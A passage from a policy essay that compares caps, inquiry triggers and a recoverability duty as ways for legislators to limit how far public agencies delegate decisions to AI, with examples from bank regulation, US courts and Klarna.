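| Recoverability duty | Staff must be able to handle 50% of claims without AI | Keep more staff in practice, or delegate less | Costly, and people may rarely use their skills |

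If both figures changed steadily, the agency would reach all three limits at about the same time, but what happened next would be very different.

Once it reached the cap, the agency would have to stop handing over more decisions, even if its AI was excellent and its staff could easily take the work back. Nobody knows whether 60 per cent is the right figure. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question. A cap also encourages disguised delegation, because an agency at its limit can hand over more by having staff sign decisions they haven't judged. Auditors would have to measure this rubber-stamping well enough to defend their figures in court.

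Caps make more sense where people should decide even if AI would decide better. Few people would want AI to settle 60 per cent of criminal verdicts or votes in parliament, however accurate it was. For such decisions, legislators could set the cap at zero or use participation thresholds like those proposed at RAND.

A trigger for an inquiry suits functions where the right figure is unclear, because setting it too low leads to an unnecessary inquiry rather than worse decisions. But an agency might wait for the inquiry to end and then continue as before. Legislators could prevent this by freezing the share delegated to AI until they explicitly vote to let it rise, much as Congress must be explicit when it delegates major questions.

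A limit could also have several triggers with increasingly strict consequences. Chin and colleagues describe how international regulators sort the world's most important banks into five groups. More important banks need more capital, and regulators keep the top group empty to discourage banks from growing into it. This system goes further than DORA's oversight of critical suppliers. An agency might similarly have to publish a full register entry at 40 per cent, test its staff without AI every year at 60, and obtain a vote in parliament at 80.

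A recoverability duty would let the agency delegate every claim as long as enough people could resume the work. This answers much of the objection that limits do harm, because claimants could still get the better service. It also fits Chin and colleagues' view that some loss of control is unavoidable and that people should make sure they can recover from it. They advise organisations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, with a plan for how people would do the work if the AI had to be withdrawn.

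American courts are an example of people taking back authority they had handed over. For 40 years, they had often deferred to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this practice because, in Caputo's account, it gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. Judges could resume this work because they had kept interpreting laws in other cases.

The duty would be expensive. To handle half of its million claims without AI, the office in the first example would need about 150 practised caseworkers, at a cost of $10 a claim if they did no other work. Genuine ten-minute reviews of AI decisions would occupy 100 of them, so money spent on proper review would also cover much of this cost. But reviewing decisions may not maintain the skill of making them, so the caseworkers would also need to settle some claims from scratch.

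A regulator would have to check this duty across all organisations together, as financial supervisors do with banks' contracts, because one organisation's ability to bring people back depends on what the others do. Klarna could promise to rehire people because there were still experienced customer-service workers to hire. If every large company had replaced them years earlier, that promise would have been much harder to keep. Similarly, ten agencies might each plan to call back retired caseworkers in an emergency, and each plan could look sound on its own even if all ten named the same 200 people.

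Recoverability would also preserve less human influence than a cap. Caseworkers who decide 40 per cent of claims can refuse to apply an unlawful policy, and the office will struggle without them. Caseworkers kept in reserve have less leverage because the office can ignore them as long as its AI works.

Legislators could combine the three forms by reserving a few decisions for people, setting triggers for most other functions, and imposing a recoverability duty once an organisation passes the first trigger. The recoverability duty would be the most urgent, because a parliament that sets a cap too high can lower it later only if people still know how to do the work.
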